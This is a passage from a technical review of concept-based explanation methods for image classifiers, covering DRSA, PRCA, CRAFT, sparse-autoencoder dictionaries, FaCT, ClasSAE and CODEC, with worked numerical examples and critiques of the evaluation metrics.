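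DRSA has no closed-form solution. It starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between a gradient step and a correction that makes the matrix orthogonal again. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues ran it three times per class for 5,000 iterations and kept the best result. For each class, they used 10,000 pairs of a and c, taken from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images.

The user chooses K and the dimensions of the subspaces. With four equal subspaces, each has 128 dimensions in Conv4_3 and 384 in NFNet-F0's second stage. MCD puts whatever its concepts don't cover into a complement, and PRCA has a remainder, but DRSA has neither. Its four subspaces have to cover every direction, including any that the network ignores or that belong to a fifth concept, which is why their contributions add up without a remainder.

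### Removing patches

To test an explanation, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues remove 16-by-16-pixel patches from the image, starting with the most relevant, and fill the holes from the surroundings. They record the logit as they remove patches, count negative values as zero, and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area means the explanation ranked the important patches higher.

For PRCA, they kept only the relevance that passes through one direction and made the heatmap from that:

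| | VGG16-TV, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.30 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 7.30 | 3.98 |
| Uncentred PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 6.07 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 5.75 | 3.80 |
| Largest standard error | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The ResNet18 classifies scenes from seven classes of Places365. PRCA has the lowest score of any single direction in every column. Its lead is large on VGG16-TV with LRP but negligible on the ResNet18, where the analysis used the last block and the errors are larger than the gaps. A small lead there would follow from the argument about constant context vectors.

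On VGG16-TV with LRP, one direction gives a better heatmap than all 512. This result supports the idea of an inhibitory signal better than the negative remainder does, because it comes from the network's response to edited images. On NFNet-F0, however, the whole layer does slightly better than PRCA.

For DRSA, each of the four subspaces has its own heatmap and patch order. The test follows all four orders in parallel and removes each patch once any of them reaches it. One baseline, DSA, is DRSA with c replaced by a, so it does not take the model's response into account. Another baseline groups channels that Network Dissection gives the same label.

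| | VGG16-TV, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| Network Dissection groups | 3.36 | – | 3.30 | – |
| DSA | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.52 | 2.16 |
| Largest standard error | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

On VGG16-TV with LRP, the undivided layer scores 5.97. Dividing it at random lowers the score to 4.07, a drop equal to 60 percent of DRSA's total improvement. Learning the subspaces from activations lowers it to 3.20, and DRSA, which also takes the model's response into account, lowers it to 2.81. Relevance is the main idea behind DRSA, but it accounts for the smallest of these improvements and makes no difference on NFNet-F0.

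Weak labels and small groups limit what the comparison with Network Dissection can show. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues gave every channel its best label without applying the usual cut-off, and only 51 of the 114 concepts would have passed it. Channels that share a label form a group, with 4.5 channels on average, whereas a DRSA subspace has 128 dimensions. With Shapley values, the labelled groups do worse than random 128-dimensional subspaces, so the difference in size may explain some of the gap between Network Dissection and DRSA.

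Separability, a further measure, is computed directly from the heatmaps and is high when different subspaces dominate at different pixels. On NFNet-F0, DRSA scores 1.94 and DSA 1.13, so relevance may improve the heatmaps there in a way that patch removal doesn't measure. But separability also rises when subspaces make contributions of opposite sign at the same pixel. Two pixels with shares of (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a separability of 4, while shares of (10, −6) and (−6, 10) give 16.

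Both tests also favour concepts that appear in different parts of the image. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues defend this for convolutional networks, where they expect different patterns to appear in different places. Two subspaces that captured the colour and texture of the same wing would score badly, even if they separated the two properties well.

The names of the subspaces are based on inspection. Zebras are the class that gains most from DRSA on VGG16-TV. The paper attributes this gain to the animal's shape, texture and surroundings, whereas the supplement describes the four subspaces as the body, the legs, the upper body and other features.

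### A watermark, butterflies and forged heatmaps

Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and VGG16-TV uses it as evidence for "carton". One of four DRSA subspaces for this class highlights the watermark clearly. On 100 further images, 42 of them watermarked, the contribution of this subspace ranked a watermarked image above an unmarked one 91 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for an earlier method that clusters whole heatmaps. A person still had to look at the heatmaps and recognize the watermark as a problem.

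The subspace can also help correct the model. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues put watermarks on a quarter of the images from four classes that the network confuses with cartons, which lowered its accuracy on the five classes from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the watermark subspace's contribution from the carton logit regained 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks regained 4.8 points, but requires making such images first.

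They subtracted only the part of the contribution above its average, because the subspace also contained other, mostly negative, contributions. The watermark subspace is therefore useful for detecting the watermark but does not isolate it, which is unsurprising for a subspace with 128 dimensions.

To see whether classes share concepts, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues learned eight subspaces from six butterfly classes together, in the first stage of NFNet-F0. They matched a subspace to a class if its 75th percentile of relevance for that class exceeded its 85th percentile over all six classes. Ten of the 48 possible pairs met this criterion. Monarchs and admirals share a subspace for white dots, and ringlets and sulphurs share one for yellow surfaces. Only monarchs match the subspace for an orange and black wing texture. Learning the subspaces together makes these comparisons possible, because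 separate analyses of each class would not show whether two subspaces for white dots were the same.

The third case is an attack on the explanation. Tiny changes to an image can make its heatmap resemble that of an unrelated picture while leaving the classifier's output almost unchanged. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues manipulated the LRP heatmaps of 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers in this way. They had already computed the first PRCA direction from ordinary training images, and they split each manipulated heatmap into the part from that direction and the rest.

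The PRCA part stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the forged one. In the remainder, the positive values resembled the forgery and the negative values cancelled part of the original. So the manipulation seems to work mostly by adding relevance outside the main direction for the class. The protection is narrow. Heatmaps from several PRCA directions already looked more like the forgery, and the experiment covers only one class at one layer of VGG16.

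### The dispute over perpendicular subspaces

DRSA requires its subspaces to be orthogonal to each other. Vielhaben and colleagues instead argue for non-orthogonal subspaces, which did better than the orthogonal variant in MCD's deletion test.

That result counts against making subspaces perpendicular by fixing them one after another, as the MCD variant does. DRSA adjusts all of its subspaces together, under an objective that penalizes a subspace for taking too much. The two methods also work at different layers.

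Perpendicular units fit concepts less accurately when the concepts are more similar. Suppose a network stores two concepts along directions 45 degrees apart. The perpendicular pair that fits them equally well misses each by 22.5 degrees, so 15 percent of each concept's squared length falls in the other's unit. At 68 degrees, the typical angle between MCD's concepts, this share is 4 percent. A joint fit could therefore lose little for most pairs, though some pairs may be much closer than the average angle. Putting both concepts in one subspace would avoid this overlap but no longer separate them.

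Slanted subspaces can also produce false counter-evidence. Let a = c = (1, 2), so that the model's response agrees perfectly with the activations. Along the perpendicular axes, the contributions are 1 and 4. Along (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation vector splits into (−1, 0) and (2, 2), which contribute −1 and 6. The negative contribution comes entirely from the slant and cannot occur with perpendicular subspaces when a = c.

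In practice, DRSA also needs the constraint because its objective counts only positive contributions, and two nearly parallel units can have huge contributions of opposite sign. Without the constraint, optimization would inflate the subspaces' scores by pushing them together. A fair comparison would therefore also have to change the objective, for example by penalizing cancellation.

In one experiment on the ResNet18, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues compared DRSA with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which learns its directions from labelled concepts and doesn't make them perpendicular. Interpretable Basis Decomposition scored 2.57 and DRSA scored 2.16. The difference is about as large as the largest standard error, and the methods differ in much more than the angles between their units. On this evidence, perpendicular subspaces can work well at earlier layers, but it isn't clear whether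 non-perpendicular ones would work better.

### PRCA in a vision transformer

The original experiments with PRCA and DRSA use only convolutional networks. LRP has to be modified for transformers because they normalize activations and multiply them by attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that both operations need new rules for passing relevance backwards.

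SubDistill avoids the problem by using the gradient as the context vector. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues applied their modified PRCA to four layers of ViT-B/16, treating each image patch's activation vector as a position. The small network that learned from these subspaces reached 96.8 percent accuracy on wading birds (95.6 for the best competing method), 90.8 on trucks (87.6) and 76.4 on domestic cats (75.9).

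PRCA can be computed in a vision transformer, and it formed part of a successful method. It is unclear whether its choice of directions caused the success, because the experiments that replaced PRCA with other subspaces used only convolutional teachers. With a Wide ResNet-101 as the teacher, the scores on the same three tasks were 96.8, 89.1 and 73.1 with the modified PRCA, and 96.5, 88.9 and 75.1 with ordinary PCA. SubDistill also doesn't require DRSA or names for the subspaces, since a student network can copy a subspace that nobody has interpreted.

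## Sparse dictionaries and their contributions to a logit

MCD and DRSA divide a layer into a few large subspaces, whereas a sparse dictionary consists of single directions called atoms, often thousands of them. An explanation of a logit in terms of these atoms has to account for the few that are active and for the reconstruction error.

### Factorizing one class at a time

*Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used it to explain one class at a time:

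1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly.
2. Cut crops from them, resize the crops, run them through the network and pool the activations. This gives a table A with one row per crop.
3. Find non-negative tables U and D that minimize |A − UDᵀ|². The columns of D are the atoms, and each row of U holds the codes of one crop, meaning the amount of each atom in it.
4. For a new image, keep the atoms and find the non-negative codes that bring their weighted sum closest to φ.

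In the running example, φ = (2, 3, 1). If the atoms are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), step 4 gives codes of 2 and 1, which rebuild φ exactly. Codes and atoms cannot be negative, so atoms cannot cancel one another. The method requires non-negative activations, which ReLU guarantees.

CRAFT opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". The two most influential atoms represented dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of shovels, which often show people clearing snow.

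If an atom's crops have no clear theme, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops with the highest codes for that atom and factorizes their activations again at an earlier layer. The reasoning is that a classifier gradually merges its representations of images from the same class, so concepts that have blended by the last layer may still be separate in an earlier one.

CRAFT measures an atom's importance with the *total Sobol index*. It changes the codes at random, runs the rest of the network on the result, and calculates the share of the output's variance that involves that atom. This works at any layer and avoids gradients, which tend to be noisier further from the output. But the index has no sign, and it measures a share of variance rather than a share of the logit. At a linear head with independently varied codes, it is proportional to the squared contribution, so two atoms contributing 3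 and −1 would have indices of 0.9 and 0.1.

### From one class to a shared dictionary

K-means, principal component analysis, NMF and sparse autoencoders all minimize |A − UDᵀ|², as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE*. They differ in their constraints. K-means allows each vector one atom with a code of 1, and principal component analysis requires perpendicular atoms. An SAE computes the codes with its encoder and allows only a few to be active:

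codes: f = σ(Eφ + b_e)

reconstruction: φ̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_d

The matrix E and the bias b_e form the encoder, and the atoms dᵢ and the bias b_d form the decoder. The rule σ makes the codes sparse. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss, which is |φ − φ̂|² plus, for some choices of σ, a penalty on the codes.

The original rule is ReLU with a penalty of λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) added to the loss. The penalty makes the codes too small. If an activation vector is a times an atom of length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, and the code that minimizes it is a − λ/2 instead of a. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this feature shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*.

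The top-k rule keeps the k largest codes and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but it gives a simple image as many atoms as a complicated one. Some atoms may also never reach the top k. In one comparison, only 46 percent of a top-k dictionary's 16,384 atoms were ever active on 50,000 validation images. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so some images can use more atoms than others.

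An encoder for the running example could compute f₁ = ReLU(φ₁) and f₂ = ReLU(φ₃ − 0.2). The bias of −0.2 keeps the second atom off when neuron 3 is barely active, but it also makes every positive value of f₂ too small by 0.2. For φ = (2, 3, 1), the codes are 2 and 0.8. NMF's step 4 would find 2 and 1, because it solves an optimization problem for each image instead of making a single encoder pass.

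The encoder makes SAEs practical for millions of activation vectors, so one SAE can cover all classes at once. Fel and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs reconstructed activations from four vision models more accurately than NMF variants with equally sparse codes. A shared dictionary need not be larger than the class-specific ones combined, since 16 atoms for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes add up to 16,000.

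Sharing a dictionary across classes matters most when comparing two of them. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) examined a basketball photograph that their network classified as volleyball. In their shared dictionary, the atoms for the ball, jerseys, limbs and people in sports shirts added to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while other atoms added to only one. For the same photograph, CRAFT gave each class its own list of atoms. Both lists included an atom for what looked like the floor, but the explanation didn't link the two.

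### What the atoms contribute

If e = φ − φ̂ is the reconstruction error, then φ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_d + e. Multiplying by the class weights gives

logit = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_d + w·e + b

Atom i adds its code times w·dᵢ to a class's logit, where w·dᵢ is fixed for each class. Because codes cannot be negative, an atom's contribution to a given logit never changes sign. A two-dimensional concept, by contrast, can raise the logit in one image and lower it in another.

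With codes of 2 and 0.8 and b_d = 0, the reconstruction is (2, 2.8, 0.8) and the error is (0, 0.2, 0.2). Splitting every contribution by neuron as well gives this table:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom (1, 1, 0), code 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Atom (0, 1, 1), code 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Error | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |

The rows show how each atom's effect is spread over neurons, and the bottom row lists the neuron contributions. Neuron 1's contribution of 2 comes entirely from the atom with the largest code, which has no net effect. Both atoms involve neuron 2.

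The error has only 0.6 percent of the squared length of φ but contributes 0.4 of the logit's 2 points, or 20 percent. This is possible because φ and w are 81 degrees apart, so most of φ has no effect on the logit, while a small vector better aligned with w can have a large effect. An error of this length could have contributed up to 0.94 points. Measurements by Kůr and colleagues suggest that real errors just before the head stay well below this limit, but a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee it.

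Reconstruction error also falls slowly as more atoms become active. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for the image embeddings of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. With a dictionary of 8,192 atoms, the residual was 0.39 when 32 atoms were active and 0.30 when 128 were, where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction.

The bias term can be large too. If b_d is the mean activation vector, w·b_d + b is the average logit for the class, and the atoms explain only how an image's logit differs from that average. A concept that most images contain is then partly captured by the bias, and its absence from an image has to be captured by some other atom or the error.

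When an SAE runs at every position of a convolutional layer, the formula still holds after pooling if each code is averaged over positions. Running the encoder on the pooled vector instead generally gives different codes, because the sparsity rule is not linear.

### Before the last layer

At an earlier layer, one can replace w·dᵢ with c·dᵢ, where c is the image's context vector. The contributions then add up to the logit only if the attribution method that supplies c conserves the logit. One can also delete an atom and run the rest of the network, but the effects of separate deletions need not add up. The effect of the reconstruction error is the difference between the network's outputs for φ and φ̂.

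FaCT avoids both difficulties by changing the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues start from B-cos networks, whose layers have no biases and multiply each weighted sum by a power of the cosine between weights and input. With the power set to 1, a unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8. A linear unit with weights (0.6, 0) would give the same output for this input. Similarly, a chain of such layers acts as a single linear map for each image, and the context vector comes from this map.

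FaCT then inserts a top-k SAE without biases and passes only φ̂ to the later layers, leaving out the reconstruction error. The logit is therefore exactly the sum of the atoms' contributions, even at an early layer. This explanation is complete, but it applies to a slightly different classifier, whose logit in the running example would be 1.6 instead of 2.

The difference is small in practice. The tests covered a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, with 8,192 or 16,384 atoms and usually 16 or 32 active per position. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 percent compared with the original B-cos networks. Processing 50,000 images with the DenseNet took at most 112 seconds, up from 104.

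Contributions that sum exactly to an output don't predict how the output changes when an input is removed. In the B-cos unit above, the second input contributes 0, but removing it changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. Deletion therefore tests the contributions here, unlike at a linear head. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted atoms in order of importance for 400 images from 50 classes. The logit and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked atoms by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices, especially at early layers.

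This comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage. With so many atoms, even 4 sampling rounds required more than 32,000 forward passes per image, whereas CRAFT uses 32 rounds for its short lists. Some of the steepest falls also came from deleting a few atoms that were active in every image and probably substituted for the missing bias. FaCT's order still did best when these atoms were not deleted.

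### Are the atoms consistent?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use DINOv2 features to measure whether an atom responds to the same thing in different images. For each image, they average the features over the pixels that drive the atom. They then compute the cosine similarity of these averages between images, giving more weight to images that activate the atom strongly. They subtract the same quantity for random maps to get the *C²-score*. In the third of the DenseNet's four blocks, the average score was 0.39 for FaCT's atoms and 0.11 for single channels.

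The random baseline is close to 0 over all of ImageNet but averages 0.40 within a single class, because pictures of one class resemble each other. Class-specific methods such as CRAFT are measured against the within-class baseline, so they can score at most about 0.6. Atoms in a shared dictionary are measured against the ImageNet-wide baseline, so an atom active only on foxes could score about 0.4 even with random maps. Because some of FaCT's atoms are that specific, part of its advantage may come from selecting a class instead of a consistent part. The test also used different networks for CRAFT and FaCT.

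In a user study, 38 volunteers rated atoms and channels of the DenseNet from 1 to 5 for interpretability, based on the ten images that activated each one most. The study drew 200 atoms and 60 channels at random, half of each from an early layer. Participants found the atoms far more interpretable than the channels. For late-layer concepts, the C²-score ranking broadly matched the participants' rankings, with a correlation above 0.4 for 33 of the 38 participants.

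Some participants saw the atoms without maps of the responsible pixels. For early layers, adding the maps raised the average rating by about half a point. However, the published breakdown covers atoms that scored 2.5 or less without maps, and atoms chosen for low scores would tend to score higher with a new group of raters anyway. The ratings also measure whether people find a set of images coherent, not whether they can name the concept or predict the classifier's output.

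### One atom in an aircraft classifier

In a small study, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny to distinguish 70 aircraft families, with 92.2 percent accuracy, and then trained an SAE on the 768 channels of its last convolutional stage. The SAE had 8,192 atoms and explained 99.8 percent of the variance.

Sharma selected eight atoms with recognizable themes, such as landing gear, cockpit regions and the struts between a biplane's wings. None was entirely pure. The landing-gear atom, for example, sometimes responded to engines, and its 50 most active patches all came from Boeing 737s. For each atom, Sharma used these 50 patches to compare blurring the image with deleting the atom:

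| Intervention | Drop in true-class logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the 3-by-3 region around the patch | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur a random region of that size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Delete the atom at the patch's position | 0.007 | 0 |
| Delete the atom at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0 |
| Delete a random atom at all positions | 0.000 | 0 |

The deletions start from the reconstructed activations, so reconstruction error does not affect these drops. Sharma concludes that the atoms locate regions that matter, but the evidence is spread over many atoms and positions.

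That seems right, but the table doesn't show how widely it is spread. Blurring a region changes every atom that responds there. Deleting an atom at one position changes only one of the 49 vectors that pooling averages, so the effect is almost certain to be small. The random control is also weak, because a randomly chosen atom is probably inactive, in which case deleting it does nothing. A random active atom would be a fairer comparison.

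The dictionary may also have been less sparse than intended. The loss averages the codes over all 8,192 atoms before multiplying by 0.01, so the sparsity penalty is light. Sharma reports the explained variance but not the number of active atoms. If hundreds are active at once, each can contribute little to the logit even when the reconstruction is excellent. Deleting groups of related atoms, which Sharma suggests as future work, would help distinguish these explanations.

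### Tying atoms to classes

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses class labels during training so that nobody has to search for a class's atoms afterwards. Its SAE learns a second table that assigns classes to each atom. An image's score for a class is the fraction of its active atoms that are assigned to that class. If three out of four active atoms are assigned to "Siamese cat", the score is 0.75. Training rewards a high score for the correct class as well as accurate reconstruction. A limit on the total number of assignments prevents every atom from being assigned to every class.

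The experiments used CLIP image embeddings and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, of which about 380 were active. The dictionary explained 93.4 percent of the variance, compared with 97.3 percent for BatchTopK. With shuffled labels it explained 97.7 percent, so the lower explained variance comes from fitting real classes. The learned claims agreed well with associations measured on new images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.02 for shuffled labels.

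Choosing the class with the highest score gave 75.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary ReLU SAE with a table computed afterwards reached 76.0 percent, so training with labels isn't necessary to reach this accuracy. Two other variants of ClasSAE were more accurate, at 78.9 and 79.9 percent, but they explained only 91.0 and 86.4 percent of the variance, less than the first variant.

Stępień and colleagues removed the atoms most associated with a class, using a benchmark that gives higher scores to edits that affect only that class. With 20 atoms removed, ClasSAE scored 0.08 and BatchTopK 0.45. With 600 removed, ClasSAE scored 0.51 and BatchTopK 0.05. So ClasSAE's training makes class information easier to separate but spreads it over more atoms, which makes a short list of atoms less useful.

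The score also doesn't measure how much an atom contributes to a logit, because it ignores the size of the codes and doesn't use any classifier's weights. An atom that represents "Siamese cat" does little to explain why a network recognized a Siamese cat. Atoms for ears or fur would explain more, even if many classes shared them.

### Different runs, different atoms

Training the same SAE twice can produce different atoms. To measure this, Fel and colleagues (2025) paired the atoms of two dictionaries one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. For top-k SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different random seeds, the average was about 0.5. They interpreted this as half the concepts reappearing in the second run and half being new, although an average of 0.5 could also mean that the atoms in every pair were 60 degrees apart. In one example, the second most important atom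 for "rabbit" had no close match in the other run.

FaCT compared dictionaries from runs with different numbers of active atoms and found similarities of 0.70 and 0.76 at two layers of the DenseNet. This comparison used another network and didn't test different seeds, so it doesn't show that FaCT's training is more stable.

The instability arises partly because different atoms can rebuild the same activations equally well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a top-k SAE and data that vary along a single direction v. If v = (1, 0, 0), the atoms (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0), each multiplied by a code of 5, add up to v. So do (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995). Atoms from different pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.01.

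With the class weights of the running example, the first pair contributes −4.5 and 5.5, and the second 15.4 and −14.4. Each pair adds up to the correct logit of 1 but shows large opposing evidence that v doesn't contain. A penalty on the codes would discourage these solutions, because their codes total 10 whereas a single atom along v needs a code of 1. The top-k rule would not discourage them. The proof shows that these solutions exist, but not how often training finds them.

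*Archetypal SAEs* require every atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the one-direction case, this constraint removes the problem completely, because every average of vectors along v also lies along v. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outside the set of averages. Fel and colleagues (2025) report that this version reconstructs activations as well as an ordinary SAE and is about as stable as older methods such as NMF.

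A stable dictionary can still be incorrect. For example, principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run but can mix concepts. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the atoms recover known classification directions and separate artificially mixed images, and report better results for the relaxed version.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a concept is divided among several atoms. A larger dictionary might replace an atom for wheels with separate atoms for bus, bicycle and car wheels. If these atoms are active together, a contribution of 0.9 becomes three of 0.3, and the concept can drop out of a short list of the largest contributions, as it can when it is spread over neurons. If only one is active at a time, each image's explanation is still short, but no single atom measures how much the network relies on wheels in general.

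A concept may also need several atoms because each is too broad to identify the concept alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tried to identify ten image classes from DINOv3 embeddings by requiring certain atoms to be active together. For the tench, a fish, one atom of a ReLU SAE had an F1 score of 0.45, and five together had a score of 0.77. An F1 score of 1 means that the selected images are exactly the right ones.

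*Feature absorption* occurs when a specific atom is active in place of a more general one. Suppose "dog" and "terrier" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every terrier activates both. Encoding a terrier takes two active codes if each direction has its own atom, but only one if a single atom combines them, so a sparsity rule favours the combined atom. The "dog" atom then stays off for terriers, even though the dog direction is still present in φ.

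Absorption changes the explanation but not the logit. If the dog direction adds 2 points and the terrier direction adds 1, separate dog and terrier atoms contribute 2 and 1. After absorption, the dog atom contributes 0 and the terrier atom contributes 3. Someone reading only the contributions after absorption might conclude that the network ignores general dog features when it recognizes terriers.

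The detailed evidence for absorption comes mostly from language models. In one top-k SAE that Zhang and colleagues examined, an atom for words with an "s" near the start did not activate on 682 words beginning with "s", and 306 of those words activated an atom for "st" instead. The two atoms' sets of words overlapped, but neither set contained the other, so the relation wasn't a simple hierarchy. The "s" atom usually had a positive score before the top-k rule, but other atoms outranked it, so its code and any contribution computed from it were zero.

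## Dictionaries learned from contributions instead of activations

An SAE trained on activations has to reproduce large activations even when they hardly affect the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1, and another has an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 20. They add 1 and 4 to the logit. A 10 percent error in the first activation produces 25 times as much squared error as dropping the second entirely, but it changes the logit by only 0.1, while dropping the second changes it by 4. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) address this bias with an SAE that still reconstructs activations but uses gradients to help select the active atoms.

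*Contribution Decomposition* (CODEC) computes how much each neuron contributes to an output, then trains the SAE on those contributions instead of on activations (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*).

### Same stripes, different contributions

Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 of an intermediate layer respond to stripes and neuron 3 responds to furniture. The later layers compute the logit for "zebra" as ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 5a₃). One photograph shows a zebra and another shows a striped cushion on a sofa:

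| | Activations | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| Striped cushion | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

These contributions come from Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each activation by its average gradient as the whole layer grows from zero to its actual values. For the cushion, the sum inside the ReLU stays negative throughout, so every gradient is zero.

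An activation dictionary with an atom along (1, 1, 0) gives that atom a code of 2 in both photographs, but the pair of stripe neurons appears in the contributions only for the zebra. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) had already described images that strongly activate a neuron but give it no relevance because a later ReLU stays off.

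The two photographs must differ somewhere in the layer, here in neuron 3, because identical activations at every neuron and position would produce identical logits. But CODEC sums each channel over all positions. Two images can have the same total activation in every channel and still have different contributions if the later layers' outputs depend on where the activations occur.

### From contributions to modes

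CODEC has five steps:

1. Choose a *target*, the single number to explain. The standard choice is the highest logit for each image.
2. Compute every neuron's contribution to the target at every position of a layer, using Integrated Gradients with 10 steps.
3. Add up each channel's contributions over positions. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this gives a table with one row per channel and one column per image.
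4. Separate positive from negative contributions and keep the positive ones.
5. Train an SAE to rebuild each column from a few *modes*. A mode is a non-negative pattern over channels, and its *loading* is the amount of it in an image.

The dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels. A sigmoid function maps the loadings to between 0 and 1, and the SAE sets those below 0.9 to zero. Every active loading therefore lies between 0.9 and 1, so a mode is either off or almost fully on. In the example, a mode of (2, 2, 0) would be on for the zebra and off for the cushion. A zebra photograph with half as much evidence would need a different mode.

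The fourth step has a drawback, because negative contributions can offset positive ones, for instance when both come from a part of φ that the classifier head ignores. A mode can therefore contain a neuron even though another neuron cancels its apparent evidence. Melander and colleagues leave the negative contributions to future work.

The SAE reproduced the contributions in ResNet-50 with an average R² of 0.85 over all layers, where 1 is perfect. The average for activations was 0.84, so the contributions were about as easy to compress. However, as with activation SAEs, a reconstruction with a small squared error can still leave out much of a logit. This can happen with contributions because many tiny ones can add up to a large one.

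### Sparsity, dimensionality and sign across layers

Melander and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index. For n channels it is

(√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

where L₁ is the sum of the absolute values and L₂ is the length of the vector. The index is 0 if all channels are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. For contributions of (3, 1, 0, 0) it is 0.74. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer of ResNet-50 that they examined, and their sparsity increased with depth.

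They conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each classification. But some of the difference would appear even if the network did not select channels. If all channels were equally active and the later layers multiplied them by random, normally distributed weights, the index would be 0 for the activations and about 0.2 for the contributions. A control with shuffled gradients would show how much of the measured sparsity exceeds this baseline.

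To measure dimensionality, they averaged the contributions over each class's images and counted the principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance between classes. The number rose with depth for both activations and contributions, and was higher for contributions.

The target probably accounts for part of that difference. Each image's contributions refer to the class with the highest logit, so different classes use different weights. At the last layer, a neuron with an activation of 1 can contribute 3 points in images of one class and 1 point in images of another. This also complicates the finding that loadings of contribution modes correlated more strongly with ImageNet classes than loadings of activation modes did, especially at intermediate layers. The SAE received no class labels, but the network's prediction had already determined which logit the contributions referred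 to. Using the same target for all images, such as the sum of all logits, would make the comparison fairer.

The third trend is that the sizes of a channel's positive and negative contributions become less correlated with depth. A single channel can raise the target at one position and lower it at another. Melander and colleagues summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also tended to have large negative ones. The researchers suggest that early channels use both signs to remove the strong correlations between neighbouring edges and textures, much as cells in the retina do.

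The architecture also makes this result more likely. At the last layer, each channel has a single weight for the target class and non-negative activations, so with a baseline of zero its contribution has the same sign at every position. Separate channels can still cancel one another at this layer, and Shu argues that they do.

### Removing and keeping channels

To test whether modes help control the classifier, Melander and colleagues found the mode most correlated with each class and ranked the channels by their weight in that mode. They then either removed the top channels or kept only those.

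To select channels for the class "black widow", they combined the two modes most correlated with it. Removing the selected 2 percent of channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. In a ResNet-50, 2 percent is between 5 and 41 channels, depending on the block. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that classified black widows accurately and little else. For the broader category "dog", they added together all modes whose correlation with it exceeded 0.2. Removing the resulting channels in the later blocks left the network unable to recognize dogs.

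Across ImageNet's classes, channels from contribution modes were more effective than channels from activation modes, and it took fewer of them to eliminate a class. Their effectiveness rose sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks. These results are better evidence for contributions than the correlations with classes, because they come from changing the network. They are also expected, since contributions, unlike activations, estimate how much each channel matters to the output.

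The experiment provides less evidence for grouping the contributions into modes. Ranking channels by their average contribution to "black widow" would give a similar list without an SAE. For pandas, the correlation between the best mode and the average contribution pattern was 0.6. Comparing edits based on the two lists would show whether the mode identifies the relevant channels any better.

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a small convolutional model of the retina, where combinations of modes explained how the visual pattern that drives an output cell changes with the stimulus.

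### Choosing the attribution method, baseline and target

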